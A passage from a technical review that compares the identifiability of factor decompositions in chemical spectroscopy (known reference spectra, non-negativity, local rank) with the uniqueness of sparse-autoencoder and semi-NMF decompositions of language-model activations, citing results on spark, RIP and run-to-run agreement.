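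*Identifiability of degradation severities* derives an equivalent formula for machines, where engineers introduce one fault at a time to learn how it affects the sensors. For three faults, the number of undetermined values falls from nine to seven, five and then three as the engineers test each fault. Three of these values are always scales, so excluding them leaves six, four, two and zero.

The free numbers are of two kinds. Some mix the unknown components with one another. The others mix known components into the unknown ones. With S₁ and C₁ for the known components, S₂ and C₂ for the unknown ones, and any matrix H of the right size,

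C₁S₁ᵀ + C₂S₂ᵀ = (C₁ − C₂H)S₁ᵀ + C₂(S₂ᵀ + HS₁ᵀ)

The terms in H cancel. On the right-hand side, the known spectra are unchanged, but the unknown spectra now include multiples of the known ones, and the amounts of the known components have changed to compensate. For ten components, the free numbers divide as follows.

| Known spectra | Mixing among unknown components | Mixing of known into unknown components | Total |
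| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| 5 | 20 | 25 | 45 |
| 7 | 6 | 21 | 27 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With seven known spectra, 21 of the 27 free numbers affect the amounts of the known components, and with nine known spectra, all the free numbers do. Knowing a component's spectrum exactly therefore does not guarantee a reliable estimate of how much of it a sample contains.

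### Why it matters which spectrum is known

For the three mixtures, the formula gives one free number whichever of the two spectra the chemist knows. If the chemist knows s₁, the free number is t, the number of copies of s₁ added to s₂. Knowing s₁ doesn't narrow the range of t, because the data already determined s₁.

If the chemist knows s₂ instead, t must be 0, and the amounts of the first substance must be 1, 1 and 1. Non-negativity had already determined s₁ and c₂, so the factorisation is now unique. A chemist who can measure only one reference spectrum should therefore choose a component whose spectrum the data leave uncertain.

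The second reference removes all the ambiguity only because spectra cannot be negative. If they could, the chemist could keep s₂ fixed, subtract any multiple of it from s₁, and increase the amounts of the second substance to compensate. *Identifiability of degradation severities* allows negative entries in its fault signatures and requires only the coefficients to be non-negative. It proves that this requirement can narrow the range of the free numbers but cannot reduce how many there are. Feature directions can also have negative entries, so this version of the theorem is closer to the case of activations.

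Sometimes a reference can come from the data itself. Gillis and Rajkó apply their uniqueness theorems in sequence, so a profile shown to be unique in one step helps show that others are unique in the next.

### What remains uncertain about the known components

The coupling theorems of Sawall and colleagues restrict the amounts of the components whose spectra are known. Row i of T times column i of T⁻¹ equals 1, which gives a linear equation for the profile of component i. This equation and those from the other known spectra leave r − m free numbers in each known component's profile. If only one spectrum is missing, the possible profiles of a known component are one valid solution plus any multiple of the unknown component's profile.

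The equation means that subtracting the right amounts of a component from every sample removes it from the data, so the rank of the data must fall by one. Subtracting the true amounts of s₁ (1, 1 and 1 units) from the three mixtures leaves (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 2), which have rank 1. Subtracting 2, 2 and 2 units leaves (−2, −1, 0), (−1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 2), which still have rank 2, so the rank reveals the error in scale. But subtracting 1, 0.5 and 0 units also lowers the rank to 1, so the test cannot distinguish these feasible amounts from the true ones.

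Non-negativity adds an upper limit, because no substance can account for more than the whole reading at any wavelength. In the third mixture, 4/2 = 2 units of s₁ would account for the whole first reading and 3/1 = 3 units for the whole second reading, so the mixture contains at most 2 units of s₁. The limits for the three mixtures are 1, 1.5 and 2, which here are also the highest feasible amounts. This limit fails if other components can have negative readings that cancel part of the signal.

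A drop in rank can be informative even when the reference is itself a mixture. In *Constrained three-mode factor analysis as a tool for parameter estimation*, Kiers and Smilde (1998) consider a sensor for trichloroethylene, a solvent, in samples that also contain an unknown but similar compound. Inside the sensor, each compound reacts to form an intermediate and then an end product, which is the same for both. The sensor records spectra over time, so each sample gives a matrix.

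The reference sample contains only trichloroethylene, but its matrix has rank 2 because trichloroethylene forms two intermediates. The chemist cannot determine either intermediate's spectrum from this matrix. The contaminated sample's matrix has rank 3. Subtracting g times the reference matrix lowers the rank to 2 only if g is the ratio of the trichloroethylene concentration in the contaminated sample to that in the reference. Kiers and Smilde prove that g is unique, although the intermediates' spectra are not. The chemist can therefore measure the trichloroethylene without fully resolving the mixture.

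### Results on simulated and real reactions

Sawall and colleagues tested their theorems on a simulated reaction between substances X, Y and K, with 101 noise-free spectra at 501 wavelengths. They treated the spectra of X and Y as known and recovered K's concentration profile up to scale. The concentration profiles of X and Y were each determined only up to adding an unknown multiple of K's profile. Requiring the concentrations to be non-negative limited both multiples to intervals, and requiring K's spectrum to be non-negative made little further difference.

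Fitting a kinetic model of the reaction narrowed the possible answers to one, with rate constants of 0.05 and 0.99999. The true values were 0.05 and 1. The known spectra alone could not have produced this accuracy.

They then analysed a real reaction in which a hafnium compound turns into a short-lived intermediate and then into hafnacyclopentene. They had 500 spectra, taken every 5 milliseconds, with 381 readings each. At the beginning, only the starting compound absorbs light in the measured range, and they assumed that the reaction was complete by the end. The first and last spectra could therefore serve as the references.

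These two references determined the intermediate's concentration profile up to scale. The amounts of the other two substances were again uncertain, with one free number each, but this time requiring the intermediate's spectrum to be non-negative ruled out more of the alternatives. A kinetic fit gave rate constants of 94 per second for the first step and 2.15 per second for the second. Sawall and colleagues call the first value unstable because that step lasted only about 45 milliseconds, enough time to record nine spectra. They also acknowledge that conventional kinetic fitting gives the same results, but their method lets the chemist see the range of alternatives before using a kinetic model to select one.

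Sawall, Kubis and colleagues provide short programs for the calculations in *How to apply the complementarity and coupling theorems in MCR methods* and apply them to 2,641 infrared spectra of a rhodium-catalysed reaction. They knew the spectra of two of the three main absorbing substances, the reacting olefin and one of two rhodium complexes, so the data determined the profile of the other complex up to scale. They describe the complete factorisation as having one degree of freedom, but it has two, because the amounts of each known substance can vary separately. This agrees with the formula, (3 − 2)(3 − 1) = 2, and with the two free numbers in the hafnium reaction.

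The theorems hold exactly only for noise-free data, and approximately if the noise is weak. Sawall and colleagues warn against using them for a trace component whose signal is close to the noise level, even if another method can extract its spectrum. SVD may assign part of that component's signal to the discarded singular vectors, and T would then lack information that the proof requires.

### Checking that a reference belongs in the data

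A reference spectrum helps only if the substance is present. Chemists can test this before the decomposition by checking whether the spectrum is a weighted sum of the measured ones, which is called target testing. They compute VVᵀs, the weighted sum of the retained singular vectors (the columns of V) that is closest to the reference s, and measure its distance from s. Sawall and colleagues require this distance to be small before they apply their theorems.

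For the three mixtures, a spectrum passes target testing if its first reading minus twice its second plus its third is zero. The spectrum (1, 0, 0) fails, with about 41% of its length outside the span of the data, so it cannot belong to either substance. But (0, 1, 2) passes, although neither substance has that spectrum, and so does (4, 3, 2), which is one of the mixtures. Target testing can therefore reject a reference but cannot confirm one. If the data have as many independent spectra as wavelengths, it can't reject one either, because every spectrum passes.

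Chemists can also test a reference during the fit by imposing it as an equality constraint in MCR-ALS. De Juan and colleagues recommend fitting the data with and without a doubtful constraint. A constraint that makes the fit much worse is probably wrong or too strict. A good fit is weaker evidence that the reference is correct, because an incorrect reference that passes target testing may also fit the data perfectly.

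### Samples that lack a component

Other information can also remove much of the ambiguity. De Juan and colleagues analysed a chromatogram of a mixture of two known substances and an unknown one. From the mixture alone, all three components were ambiguous. When they added chromatograms of the two pure substances and specified that each contained only its own substance, the ambiguity disappeared, while the lack of fit rose only from 3.1% to 3.6%.

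Knowing two of the three spectra would normally leave two free numbers. De Juan and colleagues attribute the unique result partly to how the substances overlap in the chromatogram. For instance, if one known substance is absent at a time when the unknown is present, assigning any of the unknown's signal to that substance would give it a false, nonzero amount.

Chemists speak of selectivity when a group of samples contains only one component. When only some components are absent, the group has a lower rank than the full data, and chemists call this local rank information. Manne (1995), in *On the resolution problem in hyphenated chromatography*, gave two theorems about what such groups determine:

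- A component's concentration profile is unique if every component that occurs alongside it also occurs in samples without it.
- A component's spectrum is unique if, for each of the other components, some samples contain the first component but not the other.

The first theorem follows from the complementarity argument. The chemist can cancel the other components by knowing only the space their spectra span, not each spectrum. The chemist can find this space from samples that lack the component of interest, if the proportions of the others vary enough. For the second theorem, suppose some samples contain only A and B, and others only A and C. The spectra of each group span a plane, and if the spectra of A, B and C are linearly independent, the two planes share only the direction of A's spectrum.

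Manne's argument does not require non-negative spectra, but the chemist has to know which samples lack which components. If the argument carries over to activations, a set of texts that certainly lack one concept could replace reference directions for all the others, provided the activations for those texts cover the other concepts without spanning the whole space. In *A general rule for uniqueness in self‐modeling curve resolution methods*, Karimvand, Lakeh and colleagues (2020) propose a single rule that covers known profiles, absent components, local rank and several other sources of uniqueness.

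### Choosing the next measurement

A chemist who cannot obtain a missing pure substance may still be able to reduce the ambiguity by changing the experiment. In *Multivariate curve resolution methods and the design of experiments*, Sawall, Kubis and colleagues (2020) look for reaction conditions that make the feasible set as small as possible. They identify which parts of the spectrum keep the ambiguity low and what increases it. Changing the conditions does not change the pure spectra, which limits how far the ambiguity can be reduced, so the researchers also derive lower limits on what remains for a given set of reactants.

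The best measurement also depends on the decision it has to support. *Identifiability of degradation severities* gives an example of a machine with a cooler that can foul and a filter that can clog. The engineers know from a controlled test that one unit of fouling changes the readings of two sensors by (8, 0). They do not know that one unit of clogging changes them by (1, 1). The machine passes through two states, the first with 2 units of fouling and 1 of clogging, and the second with 1 unit of fouling and 3 of clogging. The engineers must inspect the cooler if fouling exceeds 2 units.

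Let b be the amount of fouling that a fit wrongly adds for each unit of clogging. The estimated fouling in the second state is then 1 + 3b. The amounts are non-negative as long as b is at least −1/3. If b = 0, the estimate is 1 and the cooler needs no inspection, but if b = 1, the estimate is 4 and the cooler needs one. Both fits reproduce the sensor data exactly. The relative increase in clogging is the same in every fit, because clogging is the only fault with an unknown signature.

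Now suppose a separate calibration shows that clogging affects the first sensor no more than the second. Then b must lie between 0 and 1/4, so the estimated fouling is at most 1.75 units. The engineers can leave the cooler alone, although they still don't know the exact signature of clogging.

With several unknown faults, engineers cannot work out the limits for each one separately. Suppose a state contains one unit each of a known fault and two unknown faults. A fit can subtract one unit of the known fault to compensate for either unknown fault, but doing so for both would make the known fault's amount −1. *Identifiability of degradation severities* therefore considers all the unknown faults together, using linear programming to find the smallest and largest amounts of the known fault that any allowed fit can give for each state. If both amounts fall on the same side of the threshold, the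 ambiguity does not affect the decision. The method assumes engineers know the number of faults and have verified that no other fault was present during each controlled test.

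## Which assumptions of chemical unmixing fail for activations?

The theorems about spectra assume that every component has one fixed spectrum and that the components' contributions add up. Many also assume that no spectrum or amount is negative, and that the data contain as many independent spectra as there are components. A mixture of a few substances measured at hundreds of wavelengths usually meets these conditions, but activations may break any of them.

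### One fixed direction for each concept

Additivity requires that the contributions of different concepts to an activation add up, and that each contribution be a multiple of one fixed direction. The refusal direction found by Arditi and colleagues is good evidence that some concepts meet the second requirement, but others do not.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*) filled sentence templates with different days, ages, temperatures and colours and recorded the activations at layer 19 of Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B. In a PCA projection, the days of the week formed a cycle, and the colours lay on a curved surface with hue running around it. When they gradually moved activations from the average for one value to the average for the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. This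 is stronger evidence than the projection because it shows that positions along the curve affect the output.

Suppose the activations for the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, and an analyst knows only the direction from the centre to Wednesday. A Thursday activation then appears to contain 0.62 units of Wednesday, and the fit leaves a residual of length 0.78, although no second concept is present. Describing all seven days takes two directions, which can be any two non-parallel directions in the plane of the circle.

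Bhalla and colleagues model each such activation as a sum of points, one from the curve or surface of each concept present. They do not claim that networks satisfy this model. If it holds, contributions still add, but a concept whose curve spans k dimensions counts as k components. The complementarity theorem requires the analyst to cancel known concepts, and cancelling one requires knowing the whole space that its curve spans.

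Remote-sensing researchers face a milder version of this problem, which they call spectral variability. Wet soil is darker than dry soil, and a leaf's spectrum changes with the season, so a reference spectrum from one scene can fit another poorly. The reference still represents the same material, though, whereas some directions in language models may change their meaning altogether.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) studies SAE directions that are active on more than 10% of tokens. Two of these directions, found in Google's Gemma 2 2B, are nearly opposite. In one text, the first seemed to track facts about a casino and the second the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two directions separated healthcare from a press conference.

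To test this, they steered the model along such pairs and used another language model to judge which of the two concepts each resulting text resembled. For the eleven pairs with the strongest effects, the judge labeled 2% to 5% of the texts unclear when its examples of the concepts came from the same context, but 53% to 80% when they came from other contexts. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a general property nobody has managed to name could produce the same result. If the meaning does depend on context, an analyst could still compute a coefficient for the direction, but the coefficient would have no single meaning.

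*From Directions to Regions* abandons the single set of directions. It divides the activation space into as many as 32,000 regions and describes an activation x in region k as

x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

where μₖ is the region's centre, the columns of Wₖ are ten local directions, z lists the activation's coordinates along them, and ε is noise. One region in Llama-3.1-8B covers film genres, and another covers uses of the word "National". Moving activations towards a region's centre steered the models better than SAE directions did in most settings, typically doubling the score.

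This does not rule out global directions, because a region's centre is roughly an average of whole activations and may combine many such directions. But if regions are the better description, D = CSᵀ needs a different S in each region, and a reference direction from one region may not apply in another. Each region also has its own rotational ambiguity, because rotating the columns of Wₖ leaves the fit unchanged. The data therefore determine the local subspace but not its axes.

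### Directions with negative entries

Activations can have negative coordinates, which ordinary NMF cannot reproduce. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* rejects NMF for this reason. Adding a large constant to every coordinate would remove the negative numbers, but it would not make the chemical assumption hold, because the zero points have different meanings. Zero absorbance means that no substance absorbs at that wavelength, but a zero in an activation does not mean that no concept contributes to that coordinate.

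If spectra can have negative values, the amounts of the known components no longer have upper limits. The mixture (4, 3, 2) could contain at most 2 units of the substance with spectrum (2, 1, 0), but an activation with the same numbers could contain 5 units of that direction, with another component contributing (−6, −2, 2). The uniqueness theorem of Gillis and Rajkó also fails, because it assumes that zero readings cannot result from cancellation. The complementarity theorem and Manne's theorems still hold, because they don't depend on the signs of the spectra.

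Semi-NMF keeps only the requirement that the coefficients are non-negative. The algorithm in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* alternates between updating the directions and the coefficients, much as MCR-ALS does. It computes the directions by least squares, then multiplies each coefficient by a non-negative number. It also sets all but the largest entries of each direction to zero, so that every feature is a small group of neurons. The weights of the MLP layer then convert each group into a direction in the residual stream.

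Semi-NMF extracted 100 to 400 features per layer from Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small. GPT-4o-mini described each feature from the text that activated it most. Each feature was then tested on ten generated sentences, five that fitted the description and five neutral ones. More than 75% of the features responded more strongly to the fitting sentences. Semi-NMF did about as well in this test as large public SAEs, and better than SAEs trained on the same data with the same number of features.

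They also amplified the features while the models continued the words "I think that", and a judge model scored the continuations for fluency and for how well they expressed the concept. Semi-NMF beat the SAEs at every layer tested and often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation for neutral texts from the average for texts about the concept.

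In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the neurons shared by the features for all seven days of the week raised the logit of every day name by 4.7 to 6.0. (Logits are the scores that determine the probability of each next word.) Amplifying the neurons specific to one day raised that day's logit by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered almost all the others.

These results show that semi-NMF can find useful directions, though with far fewer features than a typical SAE has. The directions may not be unique, because non-negative coefficients alone cannot guarantee uniqueness. The steering test also tried each direction with both signs and kept the better result, because a feature can suppress a concept as well as promote it. So we cannot tell from a positive coefficient whether a feature promotes or suppresses a concept.

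### Concepts with opposites

Concentrations cannot be negative, but many concepts seem to have an opposite. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) gives the example of male and female. If these are two ends of one axis, a single direction d can represent both, with a positive coefficient for one and a negative one for the other. A standard SAE has no negative coefficients, so it needs both d and −d to represent both ends.

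Their remedy changes one step in the encoder. The usual TopK encoder keeps the k largest numbers and sets any negative ones to zero. AbsTopK keeps the k numbers with the largest absolute values, together with their signs. For the list (3, −5, 1, −2) and k = 2, TopK gives (3, 0, 1, 0) and AbsTopK gives (3, −5, 0, 0). Zhu and colleagues derive both encoders from the same sparse-coding problem, TopK with the requirement that coefficients are non-negative and AbsTopK without it, so sparsity does not depend on that requirement.

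Their argument for opposed pairs is based on the non-negativity constraint rather than on a count of pairs in trained dictionaries. Sun and colleagues had already measured such pairs in SAEs for Gemma and GPT-2. They scored each direction by how nearly opposite its best partner was in both the encoder and the decoder, with 1 for a perfect pair. Most of the frequently active directions, particularly those active on more than 30% of tokens, scored above 0.9. When the researchers removed the space spanned by these directions and trained a new SAE, it learned hardly any frequently active directions. The axes therefore come from the activations. The SAE causes the split into pairs, since the pairs disappear when its encoder allows negative coefficients.

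In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) works out when a non-negative code needs a pair of directions for one concept. If the concept varies along a single axis and the SAE's sparsity penalty is very small, the SAE's best constant offset is the concept's median value. For the values 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2, the median is 0 and one direction is enough. For 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3, the median is 1, so the SAE needs one direction for the values above 1 and another for those below. A concept therefore gets a pair if it is active on more than half of the tokens.

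One argument for non-negative coefficients is that zero then means absence, as it does for concentrations. This is true in the first set of values, but in the second, a coefficient of zero means that the concept is present with strength 1. The comparison with concentrations therefore works only for concepts that are absent from most tokens. It fails for a token's position in its sentence, which Sun and colleagues found among the frequently active directions, because every token has a position.

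A more serious reason to keep non-negative coefficients is that the two ends of an axis may represent unrelated features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses two features that share one dimension, with activation h = f₁ − f₂. Both features are non-negative, and they are rarely active together. Setting negative values of h to zero recovers f₁ almost perfectly, and doing the same with −h recovers f₂, whereas a linear reading of h explains at most half of the variance of each feature. An analyst who uses AbsTopK must therefore interpret positive and negative coefficients separately, or risk treating two unrelated features as opposites. If both features are present with equal strength, h is zero, and neither the zeroing method nor a linear reading detects them.

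*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes such a case in a toy network. Two features pointed in opposite directions along the same axis, and one SAE direction lay almost exactly along that axis, pointing the same way as the first feature. It was active on every sample of the first feature and on none of the second. An analyst who matched directions by similarity and ignored the sign would have assigned it to both features.

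In benchmarks on four language models, AbsTopK scored higher than both TopK and JumpReLU, another non-negative encoder, in 40 of 48 comparisons. All three dictionaries had the same number of directions, but one signed direction can replace two opposed non-negative ones. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that opposed pairs halve a dictionary's capacity. Part of AbsTopK's advantage may therefore come from having more usable directions rather than from a better match with the network's concepts.

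Opposed pairs also make the coefficients ambiguous. For any positive number c,

ad = (a + c)d + c(−d)

so least squares cannot give unique coefficients even if the analyst knows both directions. A sparsity penalty resolves this by selecting c = 0. Allowing signed coefficients removes the need for pairs, but it also invalidates every uniqueness result that relies on non-negative amounts, including those based on the sufficiently scattered condition.

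### More components than coordinates

If the superposition hypothesis is correct and a network stores more features than its activations have coordinates, the complementarity theorem fails for the activations as a whole.

Let r be the number of features and p the rank of the data, which cannot exceed the number of coordinates. The matrix T, which turns the abstract factors from SVD into feature directions, now has r rows but only p columns. The first step of the proof still works, because each known direction fixes one row of T. The second step requires TT⁻¹ = I, which is impossible when r is larger than p, because the product of an r × p matrix and a p × r matrix has rank at most p, while the r × r identity matrix has rank r. Without this step, the profile of an unknown feature need not lie in the space that the theorem describes.

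Suppose three features lie in a plane, with directions a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (1, 1), and the analyst knows only a. Feature a contributes nothing to the second coordinate of each activation. If b were the only other feature, this coordinate would equal b's coefficient, but because c is also present, it equals the sum of the coefficients of b and c.

Even if the analyst knew all three directions, the activation (1, 1) could be one unit of c or one unit each of a and b. The analyst needs a further assumption, such as sparsity, which favours c. Shi and colleagues compare the widths that different methods need to recover the coefficients. To handle every combination of active features, a single linear map needs a width nearly proportional to the square of the number of features active at once. Sparse optimisation can succeed with a width proportional to that number, apart from a logarithmic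 factor.

Superposition can also make target testing useless, because every reference direction passes if the activations span the whole space.

The theorem can still hold for a well-chosen set of inputs. Suppose only q features vary across these inputs and their directions are linearly independent. Subtracting the average activation removes the constant features. If the q coefficients vary independently enough, the remaining data have rank q and T is square again. Knowing q − 1 of the directions then determines how the last feature varies, up to scale and a constant offset. In the plane, texts in which c never occurs would be enough, since the second coordinate would then be the coefficient of b. If q is smaller than the number of coordinates, target testing can again reject wrong references.

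Finding such inputs is difficult, because changing one word can alter a sentence's grammar and tone as well as its topic. *From Directions to Regions* uses ten local directions per region as a rough approximation and treats the remaining variation as noise, so more than ten features may vary in each region. Two features that share an axis are also a problem, because their directions are linearly dependent whatever inputs the analyst chooses.

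### Structure in the data or in the network

Even a unique decomposition may not describe how the network works. Finding the structure of the data is the goal for a chemist, who wants to know what a sample contains, but someone auditing a network wants to know what it computes, and activations can preserve input patterns that the network never uses. Suppose every input consists of two numbers, x and x², and the network processes them separately. Its activations may lie on a curve that a decomposition could find, even though the network never uses the relationship between the two numbers.

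The decomposition method can add structure of its own. For example, a network might have one direction for French and a perpendicular one for formal language. If a formal French text activates both with strength 1, its coefficients add up to 2. A single "formal French" direction halfway between them reproduces the same activation with a coefficient of √2, or about 1.41. A sparsity penalty on the sum of the coefficients is therefore lower for the single direction, although later layers of the network may still use language and formality separately. Dorrell uses this argument to explain why, if the dictionary is large enough, an optimal solution can give every data point its own direction.

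This objection still applies to SAEs that score well on standard tests. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained SAEs on several tests.

Interventions provide better evidence. If changing the activation along a direction changes the output as predicted, the network probably uses something along that direction. The experiments on moving between days and on amplifying weekday neurons are examples. However, changing the activation along a direction close to one the network uses would also have an effect, so a successful intervention does not show that the decomposition divides the activation the way the network does.

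A monitor for formal French can work whether the network represents it as one feature or two. The distinction matters more to researchers who want to trace the computation from one layer to the next.

Researchers who study neural networks can use information from more than one set of activations. Transcoders, for example, learn to reproduce the output of part of a network from its input, and other methods decompose the trained weights. But a sparsity penalty can still lead a transcoder to learn one "formal French" feature instead of separate features for "formal" and "French", so using more of the network does not by itself remove the bias towards combined features.

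## Does sparsity make the decomposition of activations unique?

With an overcomplete dictionary, the coefficients are ambiguous even if the analyst knows every direction. Some weighted sum of the directions equals zero with weights that are not all zero, so adding any multiple of those weights to the coefficients leaves the activation unchanged.

Take three unit directions in a plane, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). Because 0.6d₁ + 0.8d₂ − d₃ = 0, the activation (0.6, 0.8) has the coefficients

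(0.6 − 0.6t, 0.8 − 0.8t, t)

for every number t. Non-negativity narrows t to the range from 0 to 1. If the analyst also knows that only one direction is active, t must be 1.

If two directions may be active, sparsity no longer makes the decomposition unique. The activation (1, 1) could be one unit each of d₁ and d₂, or 0.25 units of d₁ and 1.25 units of d₃.

### Conditions for unique coefficients

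*Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (Cohen and Gillis, 2018) defines the spark of a dictionary as the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. In the example, the spark is 3. Suppose two different lists of coefficients, each with at most k non-zero entries, give the same activation. Their difference has at most 2k non-zero entries and gives the zero vector, which is impossible if 2k is smaller than the spark. So if a list has fewer than half as many non-zero entries as the spark, no other list with as few non-zero entries gives the same activation.

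In p dimensions the spark is at most p + 1, and random directions reach this limit. A dictionary for activations with 768 coordinates could therefore guarantee a unique decomposition with up to 384 active directions. But a single pair of opposed directions, d and −d, lowers the spark to 2, and then uniqueness is not guaranteed even for one active direction.

The spark also doesn't measure how close the directions are to being dependent, which matters whenever there is noise. Mutual coherence, written μ, is the largest absolute cosine between two different directions. In the example it is 0.8, the cosine between d₂ and d₃. Any set of fewer than 1 + 1/μ directions is linearly independent, so the coefficients are unique if k is below (1 + 1/μ)/2. This condition is easy to check but very conservative. No set of 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions can have a coherence below about 0.033, so the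 condition can't guarantee uniqueness for more than 15 active directions, and many SAEs use 40 or more.

The restricted isometry property (RIP) looks at whole sets of directions instead of pairs. A dictionary S has this property at level δ if

(1 − δ)‖c‖² ≤ ‖Sc‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖c‖²

for every list c with at most a given number of non-zero entries. To compare two lists with k non-zero entries each, the inequality must hold for lists with 2k. If δ is below 1, two such lists can't give the same activation, and a small error in the activation causes only a limited error in the coefficients. For d₂ and d₃ alone, δ is 0.8, so an error in the activation can become 1/√0.2, or about 2.2, times as large in the coefficients.

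Computing δ exactly is hopeless for a real SAE. With 4,096 directions there are more than 10⁹⁶ sets of 40.

### When the directions are unknown too

An SAE has to find the directions as well as the coefficients. Cohen and Gillis describe an early uniqueness theorem by Aharon and colleagues. It requires that k be less than half the spark and that the data include at least k + 1 samples for every possible set of k directions. No data set could contain that many samples for 4,096 directions.

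Cohen and Gillis show that far fewer samples are enough when there are no more components than dimensions, the usual case in chemistry. If the samples are well spread and each lacks a fixed proportion of the components, the number of samples required grows only linearly with the number of components. They also show that, by coincidence, sparse samples can fail to give a unique answer. In their example, nine samples, each containing two of three components, are arranged so that two different sets of components fit exactly. Adding one more sample in any of the three planes spanned by pairs of components makes the answer unique.

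*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) assumes that every activation is exactly a non-negative sum of at most K directions from an overcomplete dictionary. It also assumes that the dictionary satisfies the lower half of the RIP inequality for 2K directions, and that the inputs cover every combination of K features with varied coefficients. Under these assumptions, it proves that no other dictionary satisfying the same inequality can reproduce the activations with fewer active directions per input, and that a smaller dictionary must use at least 2K active directions for some inputs.

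So sparsity can make the directions unique in principle. The theorem assumes the linear representation hypothesis, however, and real SAEs leave a residual.

### The same answer and the true answer

"Identifiable" has two meanings in this literature. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) calls a method statistically identifiable if independent runs give the same result up to a simple transformation, such as a reordering, and structurally identifiable if the result also matches the process that generated the data.

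A method can give the same wrong answer every time, as the determinant criterion does for the three chemical mixtures. If two runs disagree, though, at most one can be right. Researchers can measure disagreement between SAEs, but they have no list of a language model's true features to compare them with.

Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, give a general way to prove uniqueness. They treat concepts as hidden variables that generate the activations, and look for transformations of the concepts that fit both the assumed distribution of the concepts and the assumed way they mix. The decomposition is unique if only trivial transformations, such as relabelling, fit both assumptions. Chemists similarly look for matrices T that keep both the amounts and the spectra non-negative.

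In their work on SAEs, Nelson and colleagues study only whether separate runs agree. They compare two SAEs trained independently on unlimited data from the same source. An SAE is nearly identifiable if a single reordering of the directions, with some signs flipped, makes both the dictionaries and the coefficients of the two SAEs match to within a small error.

### Why a stable dictionary is not enough

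Even when two dictionaries agree, their coefficients can differ. Nelson and colleagues prove this by constructing a dictionary that contains two perpendicular directions and two more in the same plane. One such set, without scaling the directions to unit length, is (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). The activation (3, 3) is 3 times the sum of the first two directions, and also 2 times the sum of the last two. Both descriptions use two directions, but they have none in common.

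So for any encoder that uses this dictionary, another encoder can produce exactly the same reconstructions using different active directions. The theorem proves that such dictionaries exist, but it doesn't show whether trained SAEs resemble them.

To rule out such cases, they relax the RIP to an approximate version that can be tested on a trained SAE. This version covers only sets of directions that occur in the data, rather than every possible set. They combine the active directions of two independent inputs into one set and require the inequality to hold for that set.

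To measure how well a set of directions meets this condition, they compute the matrix of cosines between the directions and average the squared distance of its eigenvalues from 1. This equals the sum of each direction's squared cosines with the others, averaged over the directions. It is zero if all the directions are perpendicular, and 0.64 for d₂ and d₃. Checking all pairs of inputs would take too long, so they use the directions with the 2k largest coefficients for each input, before the encoder discards the small ones.

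Their second theorem states that two SAEs have nearly the same dictionary and coefficients if:

- both reconstruct every activation with a small error;
- both satisfy the approximate RIP;
- the active sets are varied enough to isolate each direction and to separate any two;
- for each active set, the coefficients vary freely within some region instead of, say, always keeping the same ratio.

The differences between the two SAEs shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does, if the other quantities stay fixed.

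The last condition corrects an earlier version that was too weak. Nelson and colleagues found the problem after the paper's acceptance, when they formalised their proofs in the proof-checking language Lean with help from GPT-6 Astra. The proof needs the coefficients to vary among inputs that share an active set in both SAEs, but the original condition guaranteed this for only one SAE at a time.

### Near-perfect on synthetic data, much worse on a language model

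Nelson and colleagues tested the theory first on synthetic data. They drew 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, gave each sample 40 active directions with positive or negative coefficients, and added no noise. They then trained SAEs, also with 4,096 directions and 40 active per sample, on 768-dimensional activations from layer 12 of the language model Pythia-160M and from the vision model DINOv2.

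They compared four designs. The first was a standard TopK SAE, and the second was AbsTopK, which allows signed coefficients. The third added a penalty to AbsTopK that favours the approximate RIP. The fourth kept this penalty and replaced the one-step encoder with one that revises its coefficients five times to account for the overlap between directions.

The dictionary similarity of two runs is the mean absolute cosine between their directions after one-to-one matching. The code overlap is the number of directions active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one.

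| Design | Synthetic: dictionary | Synthetic: code | Pythia: dictionary | Pythia: code | DINOv2: dictionary | DINOv2: code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
| AbsTopK | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
| AbsTopK with RIP penalty | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
| The same with five-step encoder | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

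TopK was at a disadvantage on the synthetic data. The true coefficients had both signs, so a non-negative SAE would have needed 8,192 directions to represent them.

AbsTopK found nearly the same dictionary each time, but its code overlap was only 0.487 because of its encoder. When the researchers kept the same dictionaries but computed the coefficients by orthogonal matching pursuit, which adds one direction at a time and refits after each, the overlap rose to 0.914. The five-step encoder eliminated the gap and reduced the reconstruction error from 0.318 to 0.001.

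On Pythia, the five-step encoder again had the lowest reconstruction error of the four, but also the lowest agreement between runs. AbsTopK had the highest agreement. Its overlap of 0.631 means that about 31 of the 40 active directions were the same in both runs, compared with about 23 for TopK.

Nelson and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement mainly to optimisation settling on different solutions in different runs. They add that 4,096 directions may be too few to represent the activations properly.

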